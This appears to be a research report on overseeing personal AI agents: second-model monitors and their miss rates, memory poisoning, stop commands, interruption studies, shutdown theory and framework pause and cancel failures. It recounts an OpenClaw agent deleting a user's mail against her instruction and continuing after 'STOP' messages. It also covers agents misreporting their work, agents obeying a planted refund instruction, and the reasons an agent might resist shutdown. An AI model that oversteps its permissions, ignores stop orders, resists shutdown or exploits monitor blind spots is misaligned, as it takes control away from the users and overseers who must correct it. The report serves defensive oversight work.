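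An agent framework can similarly check an agent's reports against outside records. If the agent reports that it requested a refund, the framework can look up the order on the shop's website. If it reports that it archived 60 newsletters, the framework can query the mail provider to see which messages moved. These checks expose work that never happened, but they don't establish that all 60 messages were newsletters or that the user wanted them archived.

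### A second model as a watchdog

Judging whether an action fits a request requires some understanding of both, so developers use a second language model to check the agent's actions. The agent's confident tone can mislead this second model. Advani had five models read records of customer-service runs and pick out those in which the agent had wrongly claimed success. Even with a full description of the task, none scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, because they took confident closing messages as evidence of success.

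When each method flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, a simple statistical detector based on words and word pairs caught 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best model. But half of the detector's alarms were false, and it became much less accurate when Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on shop runs, or the reverse.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor designed to resist persuasion. In auto mode, a second model reviews the riskier actions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, before they happen. This reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the content its tools return. The agent therefore can't justify its actions to the reviewer, and hostile text on a web page doesn't reach the reviewer directly. A quick first stage errs on the side of blocking, and a slower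 second stage rechecks whatever the first flags. The second stage cuts false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% of harmless actions, but raises the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it took "clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, as permission to overwrite the change's history.

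Later tests gave very different rates. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each met one planted dangerous command. Auto mode blocked 89%, while the testers, approving prompts one after another, stopped 13.6%. Apollo Research, an AI safety testing company, attacked auto mode's reviewer with synthetic cases, and Anthropic strengthened it in response. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test with much worse results.

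| Test of auto mode | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Real actions inside Anthropic | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Computer-generated attempts to leak data, Anthropic | 5.7% of 1,000 | Not reported |
| Planted commands, Anthropic | 11% of 1,053 | Not reported |
| Apollo Research's attacks, after strengthening | 7% | Not reported |
| Stress test summarised by besthub.dev | 81% of 142 | 19.8% of 111 |

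The stress test deliberately used vague requests with permitted and forbidden targets side by side, which is where the reviewer is weakest. Some actions never reached the reviewer, because Claude Code lets certain tools and file edits through without review, but it still missed 70.3% of those that did. The summary is second-hand and deserves less weight than Anthropic's own figures. However, those figures include only 52 real dangerous actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

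All of these tests involved coding, and a personal agent's mistakes may be harder to recognise. Deleting a company database looks dangerous in any context, but "archive message 212" looks harmless. A reviewer that can't see what the tools return can't tell whether message 212 is a newsletter or an invoice. Showing the reviewer the email would help it decide, but would also expose it to any instructions hidden in the email.

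### Rare harm and frequent alarms

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms if harmful actions are rare. Suppose an agent takes 500 actions a day, of which 1 in 10,000 is harmful, or one every 20 days. A monitor detects 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. On an average day:

- real alarms: 500 × 0.0001 × 0.9 = 0.045
- false alarms: 500 × 0.9999 × 0.01 ≈ 5
- share of alarms that are real: 0.045 ÷ 5.045 ≈ 0.9%

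The user gets about five false alarms a day and one real alarm every three weeks. Perfect detection would raise the share of real alarms only to 1%. Reducing the false-alarm rate helps far more:

| Harmless actions flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 a day | 0.9% |
| 0.4% | 2 a day | 2% |
| 0.1% | 1 every 2 days | 8% |
| 0.01% | 1 every 20 days | 47% |

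For about half of the alarms to be real, the monitor must flag harmless actions about as rarely as harmful actions occur. It also misses about one harmful action every 200 days.

The response to an alarm therefore matters as much as the alarm's accuracy. If each alarm wakes the user, five a day are too many. In Claude Code's auto mode, an alarm blocks the action and prompts the agent to find a safer way, so a false alarm usually leads to one retry. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops and asks the user, or ends the process if there is no user to ask.

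Counting blocks in this way is useful because a faulty agent tends to keep going wrong, so three blocks in a row are much better evidence of a fault than one. If false alarms were independent and affected 0.4% of actions, the chance of three in a row would be about 1 in 16 million. The real chance is higher because an agent often responds to a block by trying something similar, which makes false alarms cluster.

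### Faults that survive a restart

Restarting a hung computer often works because it clears the working memory where the fault lies. An agent's fault may instead be in its saved notes or conversation, which the framework reloads after a restart. NanoClaw's restart command replaces an agent's containers but keeps its conversation. HearthNet's agents start every model call from a shared, stored record, so a restarted agent behaves like one that never stopped. This is useful after a crash, but if the record contains a false claim, the restarted agent will act on that claim too.

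Zhang and colleagues, whose OpenClaw agents picked up planted falsehoods during background runs, also tested how those falsehoods got into long-term memory. The agents saved none of them when the user never asked them to save anything, 27% after a casual request to "jot down anything interesting from today", and the most after an explicit instruction to review the session and save useful findings. Zhang and colleagues point out that a saved note can lose its source, so a stranger's post later looks like something the agent knows. After the explicit instruction, the false claims misled the agents in 76% of later tests, and still in 42% when the agents could search the web.

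None of the checks above would reliably catch this. The agent is still running and finishes its work, and saving a note is a routine action. When the agent later recommends a faulty product, the recommendation matches its memory.

A restarted agent can also run without doing its job. *Wactorz* (Kasnesis, Toumanidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for agents that run for months beside cameras and sensors. Each agent sends a heartbeat every 10 seconds. If one crashes, a supervisor restarts it with its saved data, and after repeated crashes the delay between restarts grows to minutes and eventually to an hour. The supervisor never stops trying, because most outages end and an agent that was no longer being restarted would stay down until somebody noticed.

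If an agent's code keeps failing, Wactorz also asks a language model to repair it. In a demonstration, a user requested a counter that would divide by zero on reaching ten. The counter failed three times in four seconds, the model removed the division, and the counter continued to 11 and 12. Every heartbeat was healthy again, but the agent no longer did what the user had asked. Kasnesis and colleagues acknowledge this ("A repair restores liveness, not intent") and have not measured how often such repairs succeed.

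To fix a fault in memory, someone has to remove it from the saved files. The framework could keep dated copies and restore one from before the false claim arrived, as HearthNet's stored history would allow. The user would have to know roughly when the claim arrived, and would lose any useful notes the agent had saved since. If the claim came from an email still in the inbox, the agent may read it again at the next scheduled wake-up, so the framework would also have to stop the agent from reading that email.

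## Does an agent stop when its user tells it to?

When no monitor recognises a harmful action, the remaining safeguard is a user who happens to be watching. In February 2026, a user quickly noticed that an OpenClaw agent was wrongly clearing out her inbox and told it in plain words to stop. Her message went to the wrong part of the software, so the agent carried on and she had to run to the computer.

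### The inbox incident

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, ran OpenClaw on a Mac mini. For weeks she tried it on a small test inbox, where it suggested changes and waited for her approval. She then gave it her real inbox with the instruction "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to", according to her posts, reproduced by Willison (2026).

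According to Yue, the real inbox was so large that OpenClaw compressed the session and lost her instruction. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* adds that the agent was already archiving old mail from other accounts when she told it to check this one too. If the summary kept the task but dropped the condition she had set, that would explain what the agent did next.

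In the screenshot Yue posted, as Willison describes it, she asked the agent at 18:00 what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 18:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 18:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 18:03. Meanwhile the agent kept running commands. In its comments in them, it described a "nuclear option" that would trash everything older than February 15 except the messages on a keep list. Another comment read "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue couldn't stop the agent from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini and killed all the processes.

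Nobody has published an exact count of the emails. When Yue confronted the agent afterwards, it replied that it had trashed and archived "hundreds", according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. Çıtak (2026), in *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent*, gives a figure of more than 200, but none of Yue's quoted posts contains it. Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, reports that a speaker at a technology congress in Barcelona said the agent had deleted the entire inbox. The AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* says only that the agent "reportedly tried to delete" her emails. "Hundreds" is the best available figure, but it comes from the agent, and such agents often misreport their own work. The emails may not have been lost permanently, since Gmail keeps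 archived messages indefinitely and trashed ones for 30 days.

The cause is also uncertain. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that Yue told another user on X she had deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, but might have missed one. The agent said it remembered the rule and had violated it, but this doesn't settle the matter, because Yue had just restated the rule in her question and the model could have read it there.

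After apologising, the agent saved the approval rule in its memory file. OpenClaw's compression doesn't touch that file, so the rule would have been safer there from the start, though it would still have been only text for the model to follow.

### Why her messages didn't stop it

OpenClaw already had a stop command. PC Gamer quotes a reply telling Yue that the word "stop" would have aborted whatever the agent was doing, and points out that she never sent that word alone. A code change from the days after the incident, OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, shows how the command had worked until then:

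```
on each incoming message:
    if the whole message is "/stop", "stop", "esc",
       "abort", "wait", "exit" or "interrupt":
        abort the run
    otherwise:
        treat it as conversation
```

Capital letters made no difference, but one extra word did. "STOP OPENCLAW" therefore counted as conversation, and so did everything else Yue sent.

A message sent during a run could wait a long time before it reached the model. In an April 2026 copy of the documentation held by openskynet, a project derived from OpenClaw, the default is to collect messages that arrive during a run and deliver them when it ends. If Yue's agent had the same setting, the model didn't receive her messages while it was deleting her mail. The agent that news reports describe as defying her may not have seen her orders.

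OpenClaw released a new version on February 25, two days after Yue's post. The release notes (OpenClaw, 2026) list "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" among the new stop phrases, and the code change also adds "stop don't do anything". The notes don't mention Yue, but the three phrases are her three messages word for word, so her case almost certainly prompted the change.

The longer list has the same weakness. OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* now lists about 20 English phrases and says that common equivalents in other languages also work. The list doesn't include "stop deleting my email", and it no longer includes "wait", one of the original six words. The developers can't make the agent stop at every message containing "stop", because "tell Anna to stop sending invoices" would then abort the run. Looser matching misses fewer stop requests but causes more accidental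 stops. For an agent that can delete mail, an accidental stop usually does less harm than a missed one.

### Conversation channel and control channel

A request to the model travels on the conversation channel, while a command to the framework travels on the control channel.

On the conversation channel, the message first has to reach the model. OpenClaw's current default is to "steer", which means inserting a new message into the run that is already under way. OpenClaw's *Steering queue* explains the timing. Suppose the model has requested five deletion commands, to run one after another, and the user objects during the second:

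1. The second command finishes.
2. The framework skips the other three and records that they did not run.
3. It adds the user's message to the conversation and calls the model.
4. The model replies, either with text or with more tool calls.

If the framework had launched the five commands together, all of them would have run. Similarly, if a single command contains a loop that deletes 2,000 messages, the loop normally finishes before the model reads the user's objection. Yue's agent wrote about using a loop like this, so delivering her objections faster might not have saved much.

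The message then has to outweigh the other text in the model's context. In a long inbox job, that includes the original request, the standing instructions, a summary of earlier work and perhaps hundreds of emails, any of which could contain hostile instructions. The model may treat "do not do that" as an objection only to the last command and try a different one. It may also reply that it will stop and then make another tool call, as models did in the safety-drift experiments by Yu and colleagues. According to OpenClaw's documentation, a request in ordinary language "does not confirm that the active turn stopped".

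A recognised stop command goes through the control channel. OpenClaw then aborts the run, discards messages waiting in that session, stops any subagents the run has started and reports the result. This process relies on the framework's cancel function rather than the model's interpretation of the command, but that function can fail in other ways. It also doesn't reach every program the agent has started. According to OpenClaw's help page, users should ask the agent to kill commands running in the background, so that part of the stop goes back through the conversation channel.

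In a messaging app, both channels share one text box. A user who types almost the right phrase gets no warning that it went to the model. Claude Tag, an assistant that people call by mentioning it in a chat thread, uses punctuation to mark the difference. According to Anthropic's *Commands Claude Tag understands*, certain exact words beginning with an exclamation mark trigger fixed actions, such as restarting a stuck session, without starting a normal turn. A separate stop button would remove the ambiguity, though the user would still have to find it in time. Confirmation from the framework also helps, because a user who doesn't receive it knows to try something else.

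### A stop button outside the controller

Factory machines often have an emergency stop that bypasses the controller, the computer that runs the machine's program. In a simple version, an electric current holds the motor's power switch closed. Pressing the button breaks that current, and a spring opens the switch. The motor then loses power even if the controller has hung or is running the wrong program. A broken wire also cuts the current, so it stops the machine rather than silently disabling the safeguard. Once pressed, the button stays down until someone releases it.

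A stop command sent to the controller is weaker, even if it has top priority. tl-elliptec's *The stop() command* documents software for small positioning motors. The software's stop command jumps ahead of all waiting commands, but it can interrupt only continuous motion and certain maintenance cycles. A motor that has started moving to a set position completes the move.

OpenClaw's stop command, like the motor software's, relies on the program that is already in control. Killing the processes on the Mac mini was closer to pressing the emergency stop, because the operating system carried out the kill and didn't depend on the model or OpenClaw to do it.

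The comparison has limits. A motor without power can do little more than coast to a halt, but killing an agent doesn't cancel a request that the mail server has already accepted. Yue also had to reach the computer to stop the agent, and users of cloud-hosted agents such as Muse and dots can't physically reach the machines their agents run on.

### How well models handle interruptions

Many users will tell an agent to stop by typing in the conversation, so how the model responds matters. Three recent studies tested interruptions, but only one included anything close to an order to stop work.

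| Study | What interrupts the model | Is it a stop? |
|---|---|---|
| InterruptBench | A message that changes a web task | No, the task continues |
| Reasoning-model study | A forced end to reasoning, a request to hurry or a changed problem | Partly: reasoning must end, but the model must still answer |
| ForesightSafety-SAGE | Simulated situations in which the agent should accept an interruption | Yes, but only through the conversation |

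In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) built InterruptBench from 165 tasks on working copies of websites, including a shop, a forum and a map. They split each task into an opening request and a later message, and the agent needed both to succeed. The later message added a requirement, corrected a mistake or withdrew a detail. It normally arrived after the agent had taken 60% as many actions as it had taken in a run with only the opening request.

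When a later message added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 completed about 55% of the tasks, the most of the six models, and Mistral Large 3 completed the fewest, about 23%. Without that message, Opus met the full request in only 13% of cases, so it did use the new information. When the message corrected a mistake, Opus's success rate rose from 2% to 54%. Most successful runs finished within about ten actions of the interruption.

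Not all of the remaining failures come from the interruption, since web tasks are hard even without one. The comparison runs received only the opening request, so these figures don't measure how often the agent would have succeeded with the full request from the start. All six models date from 2025.

An agent can acknowledge a request to stop and still leave its deletion command running. A similar failure occurred in a run where the user specified a new starting point while an agent was comparing walking and driving times. The agent could acknowledge the change but left the old address in the map's "From" field, so its answer described the wrong journey.

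In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026) interrupted models working on mathematics and programming problems. These models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. For each problem, the researchers recorded a complete chain, cut it off at points between 10% and 90% of its length, inserted an interruption and let the model continue. The main tests used three openly available models with 8 to 24 billion parameters.

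In the hardest interruption, the researchers inserted a marker that closes the reasoning section, forcing the model to answer at once. Models generally answered better when the cut came later. After early cuts, they often carried on reasoning inside the answer, which could make it up to ten times longer. When a message asked them to hurry, models generally wrote less, but on hard problems some stopped reasoning altogether and answered wrongly. This accounted for more than 90% of the new errors when the request came 30% of the way through.

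The third kind of interruption changed the problem. Accuracy fell by up to 60% when the change came late. When it came at the 30% point, about four-fifths of the errors happened because the model did not check and use the new information. Adding a short prompt removed the loss on the easier mathematics sets and reduced it on the harder problems.

These models had no tools, so they could not delete anything. But the stop in the experiment never failed, because the software stopped generating text at every cut. The failures came afterwards, when the model resumed and had to respond to what the researchers had inserted. A framework's stop command can work the same way, provided that it doesn't call the model again.

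*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether an agent stops when told to. It tested 12 models in 1,072 simulated work situations covering 16 kinds of failure. One kind, interruption failure, has 67 scenarios and is grouped with other bad responses to monitoring, interruption, correction or auditing. In each scenario, GPT-5.4 played a user who pressed the agent to continue for up to four turns. Language models then judged whether the agent had behaved safely.

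Interruption failure was among the less common of the study's 16 kinds of failure. The average of 47.1% unsafe runs covers all 16, so it is not the rate at which agents ignore an instruction to stop. The most common failures look more like the start of Yue's incident. Agents acted on misleading context in 77.9% of the relevant runs, became unreliable over long tasks in 71.5% and drifted from their original goal in 67.7%. These failures are frequent enough that a user may need to stop even an agent that would obey.

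Four turns are also far too few to fill a model's context, so the study couldn't reproduce a stop request that arrives after thousands of emails. Nor could it reproduce one that waits in a queue, because it gave every interruption to the model directly.

### Reasons to avoid a stop

In some laboratory tests, models have acted against their own shutdown. An agent that pursues a goal may have a reason to avoid interruptions, since they often keep it from reaching that goal. Researchers studied this underlying problem in theory before language-model agents existed.

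Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) concerns agents that learn from rewards. A person sometimes interrupts such an agent by making it act differently. If interruptions reduce its reward, the agent may learn to avoid the places where they happen. Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if it eventually learns the behaviour that would be best without interruptions.

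Whether an agent has this property can depend on a detail of its learning rule. Two standard rules, Q-learning and Sarsa, estimate the value of an action as follows, leaving out the discount for later rewards:

```
Q-learning: reward now + value of the best next action
Sarsa:      reward now + value of the next action actually taken
```

Suppose opening the inbox earns no reward but leads to a next action worth 10. Half the time, the user interrupts and forces an action worth 0 instead. Sarsa learns to value opening the inbox at 5, the average of the two, so it chooses a calendar job worth 7. Q-learning still values opening the inbox at 10, because it uses the value of the best available action even when the user forces a different one. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible if the agent still gets enough chances to explore, and show how to modify Sarsa to make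 it safely interruptible too.

That proof covers learned values, whereas a personal agent mostly remembers interruptions as text. Its model usually stays the same between runs, but the agent can save a note about why the user stopped it and read the note next time. Users often want this. Yue's agent saved a rule to show a plan and wait for approval, which is a sensible lesson from an interruption. But an agent could also note that its user tends to interrupt when it reports each step, and start reporting less. Safe interruptibility would rule out both lessons, but an agent with a memory file can learn either one.

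*The Off-Switch Game*, by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell (2017), asks when an agent would choose to leave its off switch alone. The agent wants what its user wants but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the user decide. Suppose a clean-up has an 80% chance of being worth 10 to the user and a 20% chance of costing 30:

- acting at once: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2
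- switching off: 0
- letting a user who never errs decide: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

Deferring is best because the user blocks the clean-up when it would be harmful. If the user makes the wrong choice a fraction *e* of the time, deferring is worth 8 − 14*e*, which is better than acting at once as long as *e* is below about 43%. An agent that is 99% sure the clean-up is welcome has much less reason to defer. Acting at once is then worth 9.6, which is more than deferring is worth if the user errs more than about 3% of the time.

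Memory can therefore weaken this safeguard. Weeks of approvals make an agent more confident about what its user wants, and a few accidental stops make the user look unreliable. The game also assumes that the agent chooses actions by calculating what best serves the user's interests. Developers train language models to be helpful, but nobody has shown that the models choose actions this way. An agent that has lost the instruction to wait may act without treating the user's wishes as uncertain.

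Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* (2024) drops the assumption that the agent shares its user's goals. Thornley wants an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The paper proves that agents whose preferences meet some innocent-looking conditions will often try to influence the button, even if they must give up something they value to do so. The more an agent cares about later results, the more it will give up. In later work, Thornley proposes training agents to have no preference between running for a shorter or longer time, so that they have no reason to give anything up to change when they shut down.

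These theorems apply to agents with stable preferences over outcomes, and it is unclear how well that describes a language model. A personal agent's preferences might shift from one prompt to the next, but its saved task list gives it something like a lasting goal, because an unfinished job can carry over between runs. Thornley's proposal is also harder to apply here, since ending a run doesn't end the agent's period of operation if it wakes half an hour later and reads that the inbox is still full.

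All three theories concern what an agent would choose to do about being stopped. When the user sends the stop as a message in the conversation, that choice decides whether the agent stops. A control outside the model depends less on the agent's choices, but only if the agent can't tamper with it. An OpenClaw agent with unrestricted permission to run commands on its owner's computer could, in principle, change the settings of the framework that is supposed to stop it.

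## Do pause, cancel and timeout functions hold back the agent's actions?

A stop command that bypasses the model still relies on the framework to hold back the agent's actions. General-purpose agent frameworks offer developers several functions for this. An approval gate pauses the agent until a person approves or rejects a sensitive action, a cancel function ends a run, and a timeout ends work that takes too long. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested these functions in six widely used frameworks and found that each let some actions through.

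The six are LangGraph, its JavaScript version LangGraph.js, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. Khan did not test OpenClaw, Hermes Agent or finished services such as Muse and dots, which may behave differently.

### Four promises

Khan, an independent researcher, tested four promises that the names and documentation of these functions imply:

1. While a run is paused for approval, none of its gated actions takes effect.
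2. A rejected action never takes effect.
3. When a run resumes, each action takes effect at most once.
4. After the framework reports a cancellation or timeout, no further action takes effect.

An action takes effect when the tool can no longer undo it. For an email, this happens when the tool hands it to the mail server, not during drafting.

These promises by the frameworks are not formal guarantees. LangChain, which makes LangGraph, writes that its interrupt function lets developers "pause graph execution", where a graph is the whole workflow. Khan therefore describes the failures as a mismatch between what people expect and what the software does, and leaves the makers to say which ones are bugs.

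The main tests used no language model, so any failure came from the framework. Khan wrote small programs in which ordinary functions stood in for an agent's tools and logged each action that took effect. Khan also decided in advance what would count as a broken guarantee.

### An action beside the paused one

Suppose an agent handling an invoice starts a payment, which needs the user's approval, and at the same time starts an email to the supplier.

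```
09:00:00  The payment step pauses and asks for approval
09:00:00  The email step sends "We have paid your invoice"
09:02:00  The user rejects the payment
```

The pause suspends only the step awaiting approval. In all five implementations with an approval gate before execution, the action running alongside that step went ahead, and a later rejection could not prevent it. The exception, CrewAI, has no such gate and collects a person's feedback only after a tool has run.

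Khan then generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows, each with three to eight steps, one approval gate and up to three actions. LangGraph runs all the steps that are ready in one round and waits for them to finish before starting the next. All 577 actions in the same round as the gate took effect during the pause. None of the 694 actions due in later rounds did, whether they came after the gate or on another branch.

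The length of the pause made no difference, because the action finishes before LangGraph returns control to the program that delivers the user's answer. In one demonstration, a real web request reached its server 512 milliseconds before the scripted rejection.

An action behind a gate does wait, so the fault affects ungated actions that run alongside it. A developer can avoid much of the danger by building a pause into every sensitive tool, as LangChain's documentation explains. But a user who sees that the agent is "paused" can't tell which actions the developer covered.

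### Actions that run twice

A framework has to save its place when it pauses, and LangGraph saves it only to the nearest step. A single step might, for example, email the accountant and then ask for approval to pay.

```
09:00:00  The step emails the accountant
09:00:01  The step pauses and asks for approval
09:05:00  The user approves
09:05:00  The step restarts from its beginning and emails the accountant again
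09:05:01  The payment goes through
```

Both versions of LangGraph did this. LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework and OpenAI Agents SDK did not, because they keep a record of completed work and reuse it when they resume.

LangChain documents the restart and tells developers to put side effects after the pause or in a separate step. A side effect that stays before the pause should be idempotent, meaning that doing it twice has the same result as doing it once. Archiving a message is idempotent, but sending one is not. In the LangChain forum post *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, a user named Setu objects that splitting steps in two "feels like ceremony forced by the runtime".

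Delivering one approval several times can also repeat an action. In *Resume Means Resume*, a follow-up study by Khan (2026), up to 16 processes resumed the same paused LangGraph run at once. With 16 processes, the approved action happened 16 times in each of ten attempts. LangGraph doesn't mark an approval as used until the approved step has finished, so slow steps are more likely to be repeated. When the step took two seconds, four deliveries of the approval up to a second apart all triggered it. A delivery that arrived after the run had finished had no effect.

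This fault could occur in a personal agent if a phone with a poor connection sent the same approval twice and two server processes each picked up a copy. In Khan's tests, the framework's saved state recorded only one branch, so it would not show the second payment.

Crashes also caused repeats. LangGraph repeated completed work after a crash even when it had already saved the result. According to CrewAI's documentation, its checkpoints let a run resume "without re-running completed work", but Khan found that CrewAI reran a completed step. It also rebuilt its internal count from the start, so the total looked correct even though the action had happened twice.

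### Actions that land after a stop

A cancel function may end the framework's wait for a tool without ending the tool itself.

```
09:00:00  A tool starts submitting an order to a slow website
09:00:02  The user cancels the run
09:00:02  The framework reports that the run is cancelled
09:00:05  The tool submits the order
```

Whether cancellation stops a tool depends on how the developer wrote it. Asynchronous Python code regularly hands control back to a scheduler, which can stop it at those points. Cancellation worked in the three frameworks where Khan tested asynchronous Python tools. Other tools run on a worker thread, a separate line of execution that the scheduler can't interrupt, and their actions took effect after the cancellation. In LangGraph.js, even asynchronous tools kept running, because JavaScript can't interrupt asynchronous work in the same way.

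A timeout can leave a tool running in the same way, although nobody has asked the agent to stop.

```
09:00:00  A tool starts submitting an order, with a limit of 30 seconds
09:00:30  The framework reports a timeout
09:00:35  The tool submits the order
```

An agent that reads "timeout" may conclude that the order failed and place another. The frameworks differed most on this test. In LangGraph, LangGraph.js and Microsoft Agent Framework, the action still took effect after the deadline. Neither the Python version of LangGraph nor Microsoft's framework had a built-in timeout for a whole run, so Khan set an external deadline. OpenAI Agents SDK stopped asynchronous tools properly and did not allow its timeout to be set on synchronous ones. CrewAI waited for the tool to finish, so the action took effect before it reported the timeout.

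| Framework | Action beside a pause goes ahead | Action repeats after approval | Action lands after cancellation | Action lands after the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes, on worker threads | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes, on worker threads | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes, on worker threads | Yes |
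| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes, on worker threads | No |
| CrewAI | No gate before execution | Not tested | Yes | Yes, before the timeout report |

A "no" in the table applies only to the configuration Khan tested. One public bug report describes a LlamaIndex workflow that ran to completion after a cancellation or timeout.

### Durable execution solves one of the problems

Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, a durable-execution engine built to carry long jobs through crashes. Temporal records the result of every completed action and reuses it when a workflow restarts, so an action that came before an approval ran only once.

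The other problems remained. An action on one branch took effect while another branch was waiting for approval, although nothing in Temporal's documentation implies that the action would wait. An action also took effect after its timeout. Cancellation worked only for tools that sent Temporal regular heartbeats, because Temporal notifies tools of a cancellation through those heartbeats. A tool without heartbeats completed its action after the user had cancelled.

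The follow-up study tested another engine, DBOS, which repeated nothing after a crash and ignored a duplicate approval that arrived after the run had finished. The study did not test simultaneous approvals. DBOS took about three to five times as long as LangGraph to act on an approval.

### How often models trigger the fault

Most of these failures don't depend on the model, but an action can run while another is paused only if both start together. In some workflows the developer designs them to start together, and in others the model starts them together by requesting several tool calls in one reply.

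To measure this, Khan gave models ten tasks, 100 times each. Every task had one consequential tool, such as one that issues refunds, and two that only read data. A plan counted as risky if the model requested the consequential action together with a read. GPT-4o had the highest overall rate, with risky plans in 14% of the runs in which it used the consequential tool. Rates varied widely between tasks. GPT-4o reached 75% on a clean-up task but never produced a risky plan on a transfer task, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced one in 34% of runs. Llama 3.3 70B's overall rate was near zero through one access service and 8% through another, so the service used to reach a model can also affect the rate.

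Khan then connected four models to a real LangGraph workflow and ran three of the tasks that had produced the most risky plans. In 215 of 1,200 runs, the consequential action took effect during the pause.

| Model | Risky plans, ten tasks | Actions during the pause, three tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 133 of 300 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8% | 56 of 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | 26 of 300 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2% | Not tested |
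| DeepSeek (two versions) | 0% | 0 of 300 |

Every risky plan in the live test led to an action during the pause, largely because Khan's workflow put the approval pause on one branch and the consequential action on another. If the consequential tool had contained its own pause, only harmless reads would have run during that pause. The 215 runs therefore show what happens in a workflow built this way, but they are weak evidence of how often real users lose control of an action.

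Two consequential actions in one reply are a greater concern, since approving or rejecting one doesn't hold back the other. Khan looked for them in τ-bench, other researchers' set of simulated customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. GPT-4o and Claude usually gathered information in parallel and then made changes one at a time. None of the 71 replies that requested a change also requested information. Claude never requested two changes together, but GPT-4o did in 9 of its 52 replies that requested changes.

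Whether a model requests several actions at once seems to depend on the task. Khan gave GPT-4o five jobs that each called for two separate actions, such as publishing software and notifying a team, and it requested both at once in all 500 runs. Personal agents get jobs like this too, such as cancelling a dinner and telling the guests. In τ-bench, the reference solutions for 45 of 115 shop tasks and 15 of 50 airline tasks include at least two changes.

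Hostile text can also lead an agent to make the risky plan. When a support ticket contained a hidden instruction to issue a refund, GPT-4o requested the refund alongside harmless lookups in 95 of 100 runs, Llama in 19, Claude in 7 and Gemini in none. In all 121 of these runs, the refund went through during the pause.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may request parallel actions more or less often. The faults in the frameworks would remain even if a new model never requested parallel actions.

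Khan found 13 direct reports of some of these problems in public bug trackers, from users of LangGraph, LangGraph.js and LlamaIndex. Six describe repeated work, two describe failed cancellation and five describe trouble with several approvals at once. None describes an action that took effect while the user was deciding. Users may not notice such an action or may blame the tool, but so far the evidence for that fault comes from Khan's experiments.

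### A gate outside the framework

Khan argues that a framework running several actions at once has only two ways to ensure that a pause holds back its actions. It can make every other action wait until the user has decided, which loses the speed of working in parallel, or it can send every action through a separate check just before it takes effect.

Khan's SoundGate, a small program that runs outside the framework, takes the second approach. Before acting, each tool sends SoundGate the name of the run, a key that identifies the action and a note of whether the action needs approval. The tool acts only if SoundGate releases the action.

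```
for each action a tool submits:
    if the user has cancelled the run:     refuse
    if this action has already gone ahead: refuse
    if the user has rejected this action:  refuse
    if it needs approval:                  hold until the user decides
    otherwise:                             release
```

These checks enforce four rules that match the promises: hold an action until the user decides, keep a rejected action blocked, release each action only once, and block every action from a cancelled run. A thread still running after a cancellation can keep computing, but SoundGate blocks its actions. Reads and other work that needs no permission continue during a pause.

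SoundGate let no actions through during a pause in any of the 1,200 live runs. It also blocked the failures Khan had found in all six frameworks, without changes to their source code. To check whether it obstructed normal work, Khan ran 20 τ-bench conversations and approved every change automatically. SoundGate released all 20 changes, adding a median of 1.1 milliseconds to each in conversations that lasted 30 to 40 seconds. Khan wrote both SoundGate and the tests it passed, so an independent trial would be stronger evidence.

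SoundGate recognizes a repeated action only if it has the same key as the original. Khan suggests building the key from a fixed name, such as "refund" plus the order number, or from the exact contents of the tool call. Exact contents work when ordinary code repeats a step, but a restarted agent may rewrite an email in slightly different words. The key would then change and the recipient would get both emails, so a fixed name based on the task is safer.

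SoundGate also works only if every side effect passes through it. In the basic installation, the developer has to apply a wrapper of about 20 lines of Python to each tool, and a forgotten tool bypasses the gate without warning. Khan also tested Linux settings that block a tool's network access to anything except SoundGate, so that a forgotten tool fails with an error. Further settings restrict files and local connections. A personal agent's browser is particularly hard to wrap, because the wrapper has to distinguish a click that opens a menu from one that buys something.

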